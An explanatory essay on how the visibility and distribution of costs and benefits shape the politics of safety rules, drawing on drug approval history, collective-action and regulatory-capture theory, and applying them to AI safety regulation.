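# How visible harms and invisible benefits shape the politics of AI safety rules

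## What makes a harm or a benefit politically visible?

Governments have long written safety rules for medicines, aircraft and pesticides, and have recently begun to write them for artificial intelligence (AI). How strict these rules are depends only loosely on the size of the danger. One reason is that costs and benefits fall unevenly, so some people organise and others do not. Another is visibility, meaning how easily voters, journalists and officials can notice a harm or a benefit and connect it with the rule that prevented or caused it.

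A full account of a safety rule includes the harm it prevents, the harm that remains, the cost of complying with it, and the benefit lost because of it.

The harm a rule prevents consists of injuries that would otherwise have happened. A driver whose brakes hold because an inspector once rejected a faulty batch does not know there was any danger. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the prevented harm, usually years later, by comparing figures from before and after the rule.

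Victims and their families know at once about the harm a rule fails to prevent, and reporters learn of it soon after. The public can easily take each new case as a sign that the rule has failed, even if it has stopped nine cases in ten.

Firms spend money on tests, paperwork, staff and redesign to comply with a rule. They see this cost first, because they can estimate it from a draft before a legislature votes. Their customers pay part of it later, and few of them know what they are paying for.

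A forgone benefit is a good that a rule prevents or delays, such as a useful product that reaches the market three years late or not at all. The company that wanted to sell the product knows about the loss, but most people who would have benefited never learn of it.

People can observe and record the harms that still occur under a safety rule and the costs of complying with it, but they can only estimate the harms it prevented and the benefits it blocked, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule. Anyone who judges a rule by what they can observe will therefore count its failures and compliance costs but miss both the good it did and the good it blocked.

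The French economist Frédéric Bastiat gave the distinction between seen and unseen effects its classic form in 1850. In Econlib's English text, *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*, a boy breaks a window, and onlookers console his father by saying that such accidents keep glaziers in work. The glazier does earn six francs, but the father might have spent them on shoes, so the shoemaker, whom Bastiat describes as "always in the shadow", loses a sale. Society is poorer by one window. Bastiat aimed the argument at trade restrictions and wasteful public spending, so the unseen people in his examples are mostly those who lose from government action. The argument also applies to people who benefit from it, because a person saved by a rule is as hard to identify as the shoemaker.

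### Four properties of a visible harm

Visibility can be divided into a known victim, a traceable cause, a short delay between cause and effect, and a comparison that shows what would otherwise have happened. A harm can have any of these without the others.

The visibility of a harm depends partly on whether its victims can be identified. Identified victims are particular people whom an event has harmed, or will soon harm unless someone acts. Statistical victims are known only as the number of deaths that experts expect among people whom nobody can yet name. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the contrast in 1968 with a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. He argued that strangers would send a flood of small donations to help her, but that few would give money on hearing that, without a sales tax, hospitals would decline and slightly more patients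 would die.

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, quote that passage and add the case of Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in 1987. Her family received more than $700,000 in donations. Spent on preventive care for children, they write, similar resources could have saved hundreds of lives. They tested the causes of the effect in experiments, and they also describe statistical and identifiable victims as the ends of a scale, which depends on the share of people at risk who die. If 120 people are likely to die in a plane crash this year, they are a tiny share of the millions who fly, but once a plane with 120 people aboard crashes, they are everyone on the plane.

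A traceable cause gives the public someone to blame. If a patient's liver fails a week after the first dose of a new drug, the drug is an obvious suspect, but a common cancer has dozens of possible causes, and no doctor can say which was responsible. Delay makes a cause harder to trace, and even when scientists eventually find it, after twenty years the officials who made the decision have retired and the company may have closed.

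A comparison is the only evidence of the harm a rule prevents or the benefits people forgo because of it. The comparison can be with a country without the rule, the years before it, or the untreated group in a clinical trial. Harm that remains under the rule is visible without a comparison, up to a point.

### Drug approval

In the United States, nobody may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it safe and effective. The agency can err by approving a harmful drug or by rejecting or delaying a good one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a critique of the agency, compares the consequences of these mistakes. When an approved drug makes a boy gravely ill, television crews film him in his hospital bed, and the company and the officials who approved the drug are blamed. When the same boy dies of a disease that an unapproved drug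 would have cured, his parents probably never hear of the drug. The critique adds that mistaken approvals tend to be corrected because injured patients complain and doctors investigate, while delaying a good drug prompts no such response. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) places the people who die waiting in an "invisible graveyard".

Former FDA officials have described the pressure to be cautious about approving drugs. Alexander Schmidt, a former commissioner, said he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings to criticise approvals were too many to count. *Deadly Overcaution*, a free-market attack on the agency published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute in about 1990, makes his remark central to its case. Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, led the team that reviewed the first genetically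 engineered human insulin. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

The harm that a regulator prevents is normally just as hard to see. The FDA's most famous success is an exception that depended on a comparison with other countries. Thalidomide, a sedative introduced in Germany in 1957, went on sale in more than 40 countries. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, withheld approval while she looked into reports of nerve damage. In 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Americans could see from the thousands of injured children in other countries what Kelsey had prevented, and she received a presidential medal for a decision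 that would otherwise have looked like an ordinary delay.

Researchers have used the same device against the agency. The Competitive Enterprise Institute cites a study of drugs that came to both the United States and Britain. Between 1966 and 1971, they arrived in Britain 15 months earlier on average. Such figures make a forgone benefit visible, but only to people who read the data, and they don't show how many patients died because of the delay. The institute tried to estimate those deaths for misoprostol, a drug that prevents the stomach ulcers caused by aspirin and similar painkillers. Those ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year, the drug reportedly prevented 94% of the ulcers, and the review took nine and a half months, so the institute estimated that the review led to 8,000 to 15,000 deaths. This assumes that every patient at risk would have taken the drug from the first day,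 and that deaths fall in exact proportion to ulcers. The institute itself calls the method inexact, and the result is better read as an upper limit.

In 1978, Donald Kennedy, then the FDA commissioner, defended years of delay in approving beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. He argued that some of them might cause tumours and that the agency had spared Americans the exposure. William Wardell, a scholar of drug regulation, replied that one of the drugs could be saving 10,000 lives a year. Both the prevented harm and the forgone benefit were hidden, because neither man could have pointed to a particular patient as proof.

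Patients can make themselves visible, however. In October 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated at FDA headquarters, and the agency loosened access to experimental drugs. An interviewee in *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation*, a study of drug policy, recalled that officials had not realised "they were protecting people to death" until HIV patients made them see it. Unlike the parents in the critics' story, people with AIDS knew their diagnosis, knew which drugs were in trials and knew one another. Review deadlines also brought pressure for access. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter told Harvard Magazine in *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that when a deadline nears, investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in, and the agency fears their criticism.

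Schmidt's remark no longer holds for rare diseases. Congress does investigate refusals when the people waiting for a drug are identifiable. In February 2026, a patient advocate told a Senate committee that the FDA had sent at least 23 letters declining rare-disease therapies since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *FDA slammed over rare disease drug decisions* (2026). Relatives sat in the hearing room holding photographs of their loved ones, according to the law firm Goodwin's *US Senate Probes FDA Bureaucracy vs. Innovation* (2026). Two weeks later, Senator Ron Johnson opened an investigation into the refusals, as Bloomberg Government's *US Senator Investigates FDA Over Rare-Disease Drug Denials* (2026) reported.

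A patient's name and photograph show that someone is ill, but whether refusing a drug harmed that person depends on whether the drug works. One of the disputed products was uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. In March 2026 a senior FDA official told Axios that the agency had seen nothing to suggest "even a little effect". By June the agency had reversed course. *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (Bell, 2026) connected the reversal with the departure of two of the agency's leaders, so it cannot be credited to the families' campaign alone. The FDA accepted the application on 2 November and set a decision date of 1 May 2027 (HDBuzz, *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*). Five weeks earlier, the therapy had missed its main goal at 48 months, according to Nexithon Technologies'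 *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026).

Companies also have an interest in putting such patients forward. Project On Government Oversight's *Drug Money* found that when the FDA consulted patient representatives on a new plan for drug reviews, many came from groups with ties to the drug industry. The people who miss out on a benefit can therefore become visible because someone would profit from providing it, which rarely happens with a prevented harm.

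The old picture of American patients waiting years for drugs that Europeans already have is out of date. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, according to its *Advancing Health Through Innovation*. An FDA official said in RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025* (2026) that at least half came to the United States before any other country, and OncoDaily's *FDA CDER Releases 15th Annual New Drug Therapy Approvals Report for 2025* gives the share as 70%.

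### Invisible benefits on both sides

In drug approval, invisibility mostly protects the rule, because the people it harms are hidden. But invisibility can just as well undermine a rule. When a rule works, people stop seeing the harm it prevents, but firms still pay to comply, and legislators who never saw the original injuries may conclude that the spending achieves nothing.

When benefits are hard to see, people can also turn against a technology or policy that a rule would restrict. Jenni and Loewenstein note that opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement could name workers who would lose their jobs, while supporters could offer only "statistical" jobs that would presumably appear. Anton Leicht, who writes on the politics of AI, expects something similar for AI. In *Seductive Salience*, he doubts that voters will find the benefits supporters usually cite, faster drug discovery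 and fewer everyday hassles, tangible, and he expects stories of people losing work in one town or trade to be much easier to see. He observes that even heavy personal use of AI has not done much for its approval ratings. The newsletter Gradient Flow makes a related point in *Why Data Centers Became the Face of the AI Backlash*, arguing that data centres give the technology a highly visible physical presence while its promise remains abstract.

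Whether a rule's benefits or drawbacks are easier to see depends largely on the harm it addresses. If AI is already injuring people whom reporters can name, their injuries are visible evidence for the rule, while the useful products it might delay stay hidden. If the harm has never happened, the cost of compliance may be the rule's only visible effect.

### Three groups of AI harm

Harms from AI fall into three groups that differ sharply in political visibility. The first is harm to identifiable people, which usually leaves a record. The victim may be a user, such as a teenager whom a chatbot encourages to injure herself, or someone who never used the system, such as a woman whose face a stranger puts into a fake sexual image. Fabricated images are also well suited to news coverage because anyone can look at them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* notes that their potential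 harms return to public debate each time one goes viral.

Harm spread thinly across many people is hard to see. Suppose a lending program wrongly turns down applicants from one district more often than applicants from elsewhere. Nobody can tell from a single refusal whether a fairer program would have approved the loan. The bias appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions. Unlike Schelling's hospital patients, these applicants have already been harmed, but until an auditor finds them they get as little political attention as people whose harm is only predicted.

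Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI contributes to mass death, damage on a national scale or worse. Its victims are entirely statistical, and experts cannot agree on the number because there is no past record from which to calculate a rate.

| | Known victim | Traceable cause | Short delay | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to identifiable users | Yes | Often, through chat logs or the image itself | Usually | Partial: other events in the person's life may have contributed |
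| Scattered harm | Rarely | Only across many decisions | The harm is quick, its discovery slow | Yes, if an auditor can get the records |
| Catastrophic AI risk | None yet | Experts dispute it in advance | Unknown | None |

Commentators have often treated these groups as rivals for attention. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the legal scholars Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) described a vigorous argument over whether regulators should deal with present harms or more speculative future ones, and answered that they should do both. In the LessWrong forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder says AI safety campaigners have made a tactical mistake by opening with human extinction. The founder considers this their least mobilising message and thinks concrete harms close to home move people to act. That is one person's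 opinion, but the table gives a reason to take it seriously, because a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims for the public to grieve for and nothing to compare.

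## Who organises when a rule's costs and benefits fall unevenly?

A voter who notices what a rule does still has to decide whether supporting or fighting it is worth any time or money. The economist Mancur Olson explained why most people decide it isn't, even when they stand to gain.

Social scientists had often assumed that people who share an interest will act together to pursue it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that this does not follow, even if every member of the group is rational and would be better off. A shared goal, such as clean air or a higher tariff, benefits everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to achieve it. Each member does best by leaving the work to others, which economists call free riding. A self-interested person contributes only if

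*own stake × change in the chance of success > cost of contributing*

and in a large group one person's contribution hardly changes the chance of success at all.

### A rule worth six dollars

Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $200 million each a year and be worth $6 a year to each of 330 million people. The public would gain about $2 billion a year and the firms would lose $1 billion, a net gain of nearly $1 billion. The $6 might be the value of a small cut in each person's risk of death. If the rule saves 165 lives a year and each is valued at $12 million, close to the values US agencies use, the benefit is $6 a person.

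Suppose that a $10 million lobbying campaign, for or against the rule, moves its chance of passing by ten percentage points. A firm that paid for the whole campaign against the rule would save $20 million on average in the first year alone, twice what it spent. The campaign for the rule would be worth almost $200 million a year to the public as a whole, but a citizen who gave $10 would be paying for a millionth of it and could expect to gain less than a ten-thousandth of a cent a year. For most people, even the time it takes to read about the rule is worth more than the $6 they would get from it.

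Olson expected small groups to take some voluntary action, but usually less than would be best for the group. In the example, a firm that acts alone stops spending when another dollar saves it less than a dollar, even though that dollar might save the five firms several dollars in total. He also noticed that small members tend to exploit large ones. If one firm faced a cost of $600 million and the other four $100 million each, the largest would have the most reason to pay for the lobbyists, and the rest could benefit without paying.

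Some large groups do organise, and Olson thought they needed either coercion or a separate reward that goes only to those who contribute. Compulsory membership keeps unions going, and he argued that the political power of big associations is mostly a by-product of other things they do for their members. This part of the theory had little evidence at first, and six years later the economist George Stigler remarked that nobody had tested it.

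Statistical victims cannot organise, because they don't know that they have a stake. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* (Cameron, 2016), a chapter of a guide to political analysis, gives the example of future victims of gun violence, who "don't even know who they are". Nor do the 165 people whom the imaginary rule would save each year. If the rule fails and they die, their families will know, and will have far more than $6 at stake. The deaths turn a diffuse benefit into a concentrated one, which helps to explain why bereaved relatives lead many safety campaigns.

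### Stigler and Peltzman on regulation

The economist George Stigler used this reasoning to explain who benefits from regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, whereas many economists then assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. An industry wants things that only the state can provide: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, curbs on competing products and fixed prices. Political parties want votes and money, which the industry can supply. Each consumer loses too little to make finding out worthwhile.

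His leading example was the US limit on oil imports, which cost the public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of half that would have been worth as much to the refiners, but they would have had to share it with every new company it drew into the business.

Stigler also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. If interest groups decided the limits, the limits should have been looser where many farmers owned trucks and where rail journeys were long, because trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances. Both predictions held, and together with the quality of a state's roads, these factors accounted for half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also expected states to license an occupation earlier where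 it was larger and more urban, but fewer than half of his estimates were statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust".

In 1976 Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, asked why industries rarely get everything they want. In his model, an official gains support from producers as their profits rise and loses it from consumers as prices rise. A slight cut from the price that maximises the industry's profit costs producers almost nothing but still pleases consumers. The official therefore sets a lower price, somewhere between those of free competition and a perfect cartel. By this reasoning, the five firms would get a weakened rule more often than no rule.

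Many people now associate Stigler's article with regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to favour the regulated industry over the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses and gives the article's most famous line as the main example.

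Airlines show how far the claim can mislead. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American air routes and fares, and Stigler wrote in 1971 that it had not let in one new major airline since 1938. Deregulation still began in the 1970s, and the board closed in 1985. According to the Cato Institute's *What Makes Reform Happen*, the pure interest-group model implies that reform is least likely where policy has strayed furthest from serving the public, so the airlines' protection should have been safe.

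### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture theory explained too little. In the late 1970s he sent students to study how government agencies behaved in practice, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, and he published the results in 1980 in a book of the same name. In his concluding chapter he sorted regulation by whether its costs and benefits are each concentrated (falling heavily on a few) or diffuse (falling lightly on many).

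| Kind of politics | Benefits | Costs | Example | What it tends to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Concentrated | Diffuse | The Civil Aeronautics Board | Protection or subsidy for the organised beneficiaries |
| Entrepreneurial | Diffuse | Concentrated | Laws on car safety and air pollution | Usually nothing, but sometimes a strict rule after a public campaign |
| Majoritarian | Diffuse | Diffuse | The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 | Seldom any change, but a broad law when general opinion favours one |
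| Interest-group | Concentrated | Concentrated | Workplace safety, with unions against employers | A bargain that each side tries to reopen |

The board is the purest case of client politics, because it existed partly to make airlines strong, and a handful of airlines cared far more about fares than any passenger did. In majoritarian politics nobody has much reason to lobby, so the outcome depends on broad opinion and ideology. Cameron's example is asteroid defence, which no group opposes but which also has no strong group demanding it.

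The six-dollar rule is an example of entrepreneurial politics. So is clean air: the political scientist Melnick describes people who want to breathe it as a classic case of a large, disorganised population, while the costs fall on relatively few companies. Olson's theory suggests that such laws should almost never pass, yet Congress passed several in the 1960s and 1970s. Wilson credited policy entrepreneurs, people who work to raise a problem and promote a ready solution. The best known is Ralph Nader, who attacked the car industry in 1965, a year before a federal safety law. Such a campaigner needs the issue to have high salience at the right moment, meaning that the public gives it a lot of weight compared with other issues.

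Wilson's scheme classifies rules by their *perceived* costs and benefits, though summaries often leave out "perceived". People act on what they think a rule will do to them. A company that wrongly expects a rule to ruin it will lobby as hard as one that expects this correctly, and a public that has never seen the harm a rule prevents may think the rule has no benefit. Persuasion can therefore move a rule from one category to another without any change to its text.

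### Does the distribution come first?

Cameron rejects Wilson's starting point, arguing that who pays for a policy and who gains from it is itself a result of politics. If the five firms are powerful enough, they may get the legislature to pay for the safety equipment from taxes. The costs then become diffuse because the firms had already organised, so the distribution of costs and benefits cannot explain the politics. Cameron keeps Wilson's four category names but sorts issues by whether each side is organised, meaning that it understands its interests, has a workable programme, can act together, and can reward or punish politicians.

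High stakes do not guarantee that a group will organise. By the mid to late 1950s, American state hospitals held about 560,000 mentally ill people. In 1963 reformers won federal money for local centres to replace the hospitals, and they expected patients and their families to lobby for continued funding. Few groups had more to gain, but in most states no strong lobby appeared. Hospital workers and the towns that depended on the hospitals did fight the closures. Wilson's scheme would class the benefits of the new centres as concentrated, while Cameron's classes the patients as unorganised, which fits what happened better.

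Cameron's version is safer but less informative, though, because knowing that a group is organised comes close to knowing that it will win. It also doesn't explain why some groups organise, and Cameron's own answer to that question includes the number of members, their wealth and the size of their stakes, which brings back much of Wilson's distribution of costs and benefits. Before anyone has proposed a rule, its costs and benefits may be the only things an analyst can estimate. Their distribution is best treated as a first guess about who will organise, to be corrected when the groups are known.

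Neither scheme is based on much measurement. Cameron considers a new law most likely under client politics, less likely under interest-group politics, and unlikely under the other two, but says he has no hard data. He cites Paul Burstein's study of a random sample of proposals before Congress in 1989 and 1990. Most of the proposals failed, many drew no visible advocacy, and no single tactic predicted success well. Burstein relied on public sources such as newspapers, so he would have missed quiet lobbying, where these theories expect industry to be strongest.

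A rule can also change category over time, so any classification needs a date. Cameron suggests that neither side was well organised when Congress created Social Security, the federal pension scheme, in 1935. Cutting it today would spread small gains across younger workers and concentrate losses on retired people, who are among the best-organised groups in the country. Electricity pricing was long a matter of client politics, but in some states environmental and consumer groups now fight the utilities over it. Campaigners sometimes try to cause such a change, for instance by organising the beneficiaries.

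### Ideas, officials and ignorance

Wilson did not think that material interests explain everything, and he compared a single explanation of regulatory politics to a single explanation of disease. In *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's book, DeLong (1982) emphasises how much influence Wilson gave to the people inside agencies. Engineers, lawyers and economists bring their professions' standards with them, and an agency's choices depend partly on "what its executives learned in college a decade or two earlier".

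Officials also fear scandal and ridicule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety agency, got into more trouble for requiring split toilet seats and warning farmers about slippery manure than for anything important it did. The Environmental Protection Agency would not seriously consider charging companies for their waste water because critics might say it was selling licences to pollute. The distribution of costs and benefits explains little in either case. Wilson thought that agencies often write rules for unlikely events because their officials are afraid, and that outsiders mistake this for a desire for power.

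DeLong also passes on a question from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when, as is common, nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. Wilson's table has no row for this case. That is a serious gap for new technologies, because a company may not know whether a rule will ruin or protect it, and members of the public may not know whether they are in danger.

### Campaigners and firms on the same side

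Some rules have support both from people who believe in them and from companies that expect to profit. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in his theory of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked the same law because it removed their legal competition for a day. Even if the two groups never meet, the believers give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the rule, and the companies supply money and persistence.

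Law and Libecap (2004), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, used legislative histories and statistical evidence to study the US Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906. Some producers wanted the Act because it would put competitors at a disadvantage, while reformers wanted more certainty about the quality of food and drugs. Journalists and federal officials also pushed for it. Law and Libecap concluded that all three explanations were right, so neither public protection nor capture alone accounts for the Act.

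Firms can profit from a rule that costs them money if it costs their rivals more. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's later view, milder than Stigler's, that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still hold back competition. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can bear the expense more easily than small ones. American banking reforms in 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but compliance costs drove many smaller banks out of the business. The biggest losers may be companies that cannot lobby because they do not exist yet.

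But regulation does not always favour the biggest firms. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private governance, applies Yandle's theory to AI. It accepts that many safety campaigners are sincere, but argues that their warnings give cover to established developers who want to raise their rivals' costs. It points out that five or six companies have traded the technical lead, with another ten close behind, so the leaders have reason to want protection. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson, who is also wary of new technology laws, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that badly designed restrictions have concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, and so favour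 companies such as Google and Facebook.

These arguments are about incentives, and whether AI companies have in fact shaped rules this way is a separate question. A company's gain from a rule is also weak evidence of how the rule affects the public. A testing requirement that keeps small companies out of the drug market may also keep out dangerous drugs, and a rule whose benefits are spread across many people may not pass without a wealthy ally.

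### An industry that gains power as it grows

Olson, Stigler and Wilson mostly describe groups that already exist. Steven Callander, of Stanford's business school, asks what happens while an industry is still forming. In *Regulating AI* (2025), he describes a government that would do best to set good rules early, before the industry has much influence, but does not yet know what good rules are. It learns mainly by watching people use the technology, so it learns faster as the industry grows, but the industry's political power grows too. By the time officials know which rule they want, companies may be strong enough to stop it.

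In this account, an industry's power depends on how many votes it and its suppliers can deliver, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has, and whether its voters live where the electoral system gives their votes more weight. A rich company with few employees may be weaker than it looks. But money can still bring a lot of power, and Callander cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

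Delay therefore changes who wins. In the six-dollar example, suppose the five firms were start-ups when scientists first suspected the danger. Each might have had $1 million at stake, too little to justify a $10 million campaign, and a legislature could have passed the rule with almost no opposition. Ten years later the evidence is better and the rule is easier to design, but the firms each have $200 million at stake.

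Callander adds that early companies can use their influence against later ones by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own methods. Newcomers then have reason to copy the leaders, and better approaches may go untried.

Slowing the industry down would not necessarily help. If learning and political power both depend on the industry's size, slower growth delays both and leaves the outcome of the race unchanged. Callander instead proposes weakening the link between size and power. A legislature could act early to give an independent agency, perhaps a new one, authority over AI, so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly regulator. It could also keep the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts with many jobs and a popular message. He recognises that the industry might capture the agency.

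The chapter is a short sketch without data, and its gloomiest result depends on the industry acting together. Callander himself hopes that rival AI firms will lobby against one another and reveal information about the technology in the process.

### One AI rule, two classifications

A rule might require frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to test each new model for dangerous abilities and have an outside auditor check the results before release.

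A rule requiring safety tests looks like entrepreneurial politics. A few companies would pay for the tests and lose some weeks of sales. If the tests lower the chance of a catastrophe, everyone is slightly safer, but nobody will know who was saved. The theory predicts that the companies will fight the rule and usually win, unless a campaigner can rouse the public.

The same rule can also look like client politics. Suppose the tests and audits cost $20 million a year whatever a company's size. A developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. The established companies gain protection from new rivals, and the burden is spread among customers, who pay slightly more and have less choice. If so, the leading developers should support the rule, and it should pass fairly easily.

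Both classifications are defensible. The choice depends partly on the rule's threshold. If the rule covers only companies that spend enormous sums on training models, start-ups are exempt, at least until they grow, and the client reading is much weaker. It also depends on the alternative companies expect. A company that would prefer no rule may still welcome this one if it expects something harsher, a motive R Street also mentions. An analyst must also decide how much weight to give companies that do not yet exist, and whether the public perceives any benefit at all. Schuck's question fully applies here, because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

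To test the theory fairly, an analyst has to classify a rule from its text and likely costs before checking who supported or fought it. Classifying the rule by who lobbied for it makes the theory circular, because an analyst who calls a rule client politics whenever companies support it, and entrepreneurial politics whenever they resist it, can never be wrong.

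## When does public attention defeat organised opposition?

Industries sometimes lose, even on rules they have resisted for decades, although in the six-dollar example five firms should beat 330 million citizens almost every time. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), explains such defeats by a rise in the issue's salience, which he defines as "its importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues" (quoted in Understanding Society, *Quiet politics*, 2011).

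An issue's salience is relative to that of other issues. A voter may want strict rules on banks, oil rigs and meat, and still choose a candidate because of the price of petrol. She may tell a pollster that she supports a rule, but its salience depends on whether she would think of it without a prompt and whether it might change her vote. Large majorities can favour a rule, as they do in polls about AI, while legislators ignore it without losing votes.

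Pollsters usually measure salience with an open question, such as Gallup's, which asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the nation. An issue scores only if people think of it themselves and rank it above everything else, so most issues score close to zero. Researchers also count news stories, but Lavertu (2013), in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, considers the Gallup question a better guide to the public's priorities because newspaper counts mostly reflect what matters to politicians and other elites. However, a recession can lower the share of people who name any other problem in the poll, even if nobody has stopped caring about it.

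Public attention can shift quickly. In March 2014, only 13% of British adults put Europe among their top three concerns for the next general election, but within a few years leaving the European Union dominated British politics. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, use this case to argue that no issue is inherently prominent. Parties, campaigners and journalists make issues prominent, and business often works to prevent this.

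### Quiet politics

Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The countries ended up with very different rules, but in each one the managers of large firms got what they wanted, often against substantial political opposition. Few voters have a view on takeover law, so legislators and journalists knew less about it than the managers did and had little reason to learn more. Culpepper thinks deference to managers' expertise, together with skilled lobbying, gives them more influence than their campaign donations do. He calls this kind of rule-making quiet politics.

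In 1997 a Dutch committee under a former chief executive drew up a voluntary code of corporate governance. Companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange had seats on the committee, but unions did not. Dutch firms essentially ignored the code's forty recommendations. Culpepper points out that managers mainly wanted to keep their takeover defences, and they did, though finance scholars cite the episode as a failure of self-regulation.

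His general claim is that business loses power as an issue gets more public attention. When voters are watching, a politician can win votes by opposing the managers, and newspapers have a reason to pay someone to master the details. This happened with executive pay in Switzerland. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the public learned how much managers could earn even when their companies failed. Campaigners gathered the 100,000 signatures needed for a referendum against "fat-cat" salaries. Business opposed the proposal, but 67.9% of voters approved it in 2013.

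Culpepper also distinguishes formal rules, like statutes, from informal ones, like voluntary codes. Combining this distinction with salience gives four settings.

| | Formal rules | Informal rules |
|---|---|---|
| High salience | Partisan contestation: parties compete for votes over the issue | Social partner bargaining: employers and unions negotiate while the public watches |
| Low salience | Bureaucratic network negotiation: officials and lobbyists settle the details | Private interest governance: organised interests write their own rules |

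Business is strongest under private interest governance, which includes the Dutch committee, and weakest under partisan contestation. Ibsen, Ellersgaard and Grau Larsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics, Trade Unions, and the Political Elite Network*, found it hard to separate formal from informal rule-making in Denmark, where unions and employers make highly formal rules by themselves. They instead distinguish rules made in parliament from rules made outside it. They also found that business is not the only winner from quiet politics. Leaders of the Danish metalworkers' union made private deals with exporting companies, and other unions and their members resisted once the press reported who would lose.

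Business does not automatically get its way when an issue attracts little public attention. Simstich (2025) points out in *Policy Design Below the Political Radar* that specialist officials also have the most freedom then. Their expertise may help them resist companies.

Business does not always lose in public. German banks objected to new European capital requirements, which would have made them fund more of their lending with their owners' money. They persuaded other companies and the unions that small firms would find it harder to borrow, and the European Union loosened the rules. Swiss business associations defeated a proposed inheritance tax by warning that investment would leave the country. Business was united both times, and it made a concentrated cost look diffuse, in Wilson's terms, by convincing many people that they would share it. When companies disagree, governments can play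 them off against one another. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, describes how large British banks stopped defending their common interests after the financial crisis and each fought for its own once it was clear that structural reform was coming.

These cases illustrate the theory but do not show how often it holds. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) examined more than a thousand organisations that took positions on European legislation. Business did worse overall than citizen groups, but it could protect its interests where groups were not in open conflict or where the elected European Parliament had little say. Conflict between groups is not the same as salience, so this supports Culpepper only indirectly, but the pattern is what he would expect.

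### Issues that are prominent and hard to understand

Takeover law is both obscure and technical, so it is hard to tell which property protects managers. In 1986 the political scientist William Gormley separated the two by classifying issues by salience (how closely the public follows them) and complexity. Simple issues that few people follow produce what he called street-level politics, in which front-line officials largely decide for themselves. Complex issues that few people follow produce board room politics, between companies and senior officials. Simple issues that many people follow produce hearing room politics, in which citizens' groups and politicians take the lead.

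An issue that is both prominent and complex produces what Gormley called "operating room politics". Politicians want voters to see them act but cannot easily judge the remedies, so they depend on experts. Citizens' groups can raise the alarm but are badly placed to argue about the details. In his earlier book on electricity and telephone regulation, *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation* (1983), Gormley expected such groups to be effective mainly when an issue was not very technical. He distinguished them from "proxy advocates", officials such as a state attorney general who argue on consumers' behalf. An attorney general can hire accountants and engineers, which a residents' association usually can't.

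Public attention may get a law passed on a complex subject without deciding what the law requires. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, for example, reformed American banking after the financial crisis, but one financial lobbyist estimated that it settled no more than a quarter of the details and left the rest to agencies. The Consumer Bankers Association stopped lobbying Congress well before the vote to prepare to lobby the agencies, where consumer groups would no longer have an angry public behind them.

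Lavertu tested whether this is typical, using 247 major US laws from 1947 to 1992. By one measure, laws on subjects that usually get little public attention had 48% more provisions handing decisions to agencies than laws on prominent subjects. Public attention seems to make Congress more specific, while complexity makes it less so. The gap came mainly from lasting differences between subjects, not from the public mood when a law passed, which suggests that a brief burst of attention to an obscure subject will do little to limit agencies' discretion.

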